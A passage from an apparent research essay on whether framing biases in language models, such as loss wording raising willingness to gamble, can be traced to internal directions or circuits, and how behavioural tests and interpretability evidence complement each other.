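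These findings make it plausible that one recurring bias has many local causes, but a failed transfer doesn't prove that it does. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that different components can carry similar information in different templates. A successful transfer can also be misleading, because a direction may track something more general than a bias. According to *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), directions that seem to represent social bias, correctness or safety instead reflect how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on particular answers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that removing the components important for one task hurt another task about as much as removing that other task's own components.

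### What internal evidence adds

A genuine bias, in the sense used here, can have more than one internal cause. If loss wording makes a model more willing to gamble in nearly every new story, someone who asks it for advice faces the same problem however many mechanisms produce the shift. Researchers can establish that a shift is this consistent with a well-varied behavioural test, without looking inside the model. Internal evidence can't replace such a test, because researchers need varied scenarios to find out whether a direction in the model's activations represents the bias.

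Internal evidence is more useful when the behavioural test has not covered some cases. If intervening on a direction found in business stories also removes the shift in medical stories, works better than intervening on random directions, and leaves the control answers unchanged, there is good reason to expect the bias in a third, untested domain. This result would also help developers decide whether one repair is likely to be enough.

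A direction could also help predict which new scenarios will show a large shift. In the constructed framing test with 100 scenarios, the likely range for a new scenario was about 78 points wide. If the strength of an internal signal explained half the variance between scenarios, the range would shrink to about 55 points. To test this, a researcher would record the signal in scenarios not used to find the direction, predict each scenario's effect from it, and only then collect the model's answers.
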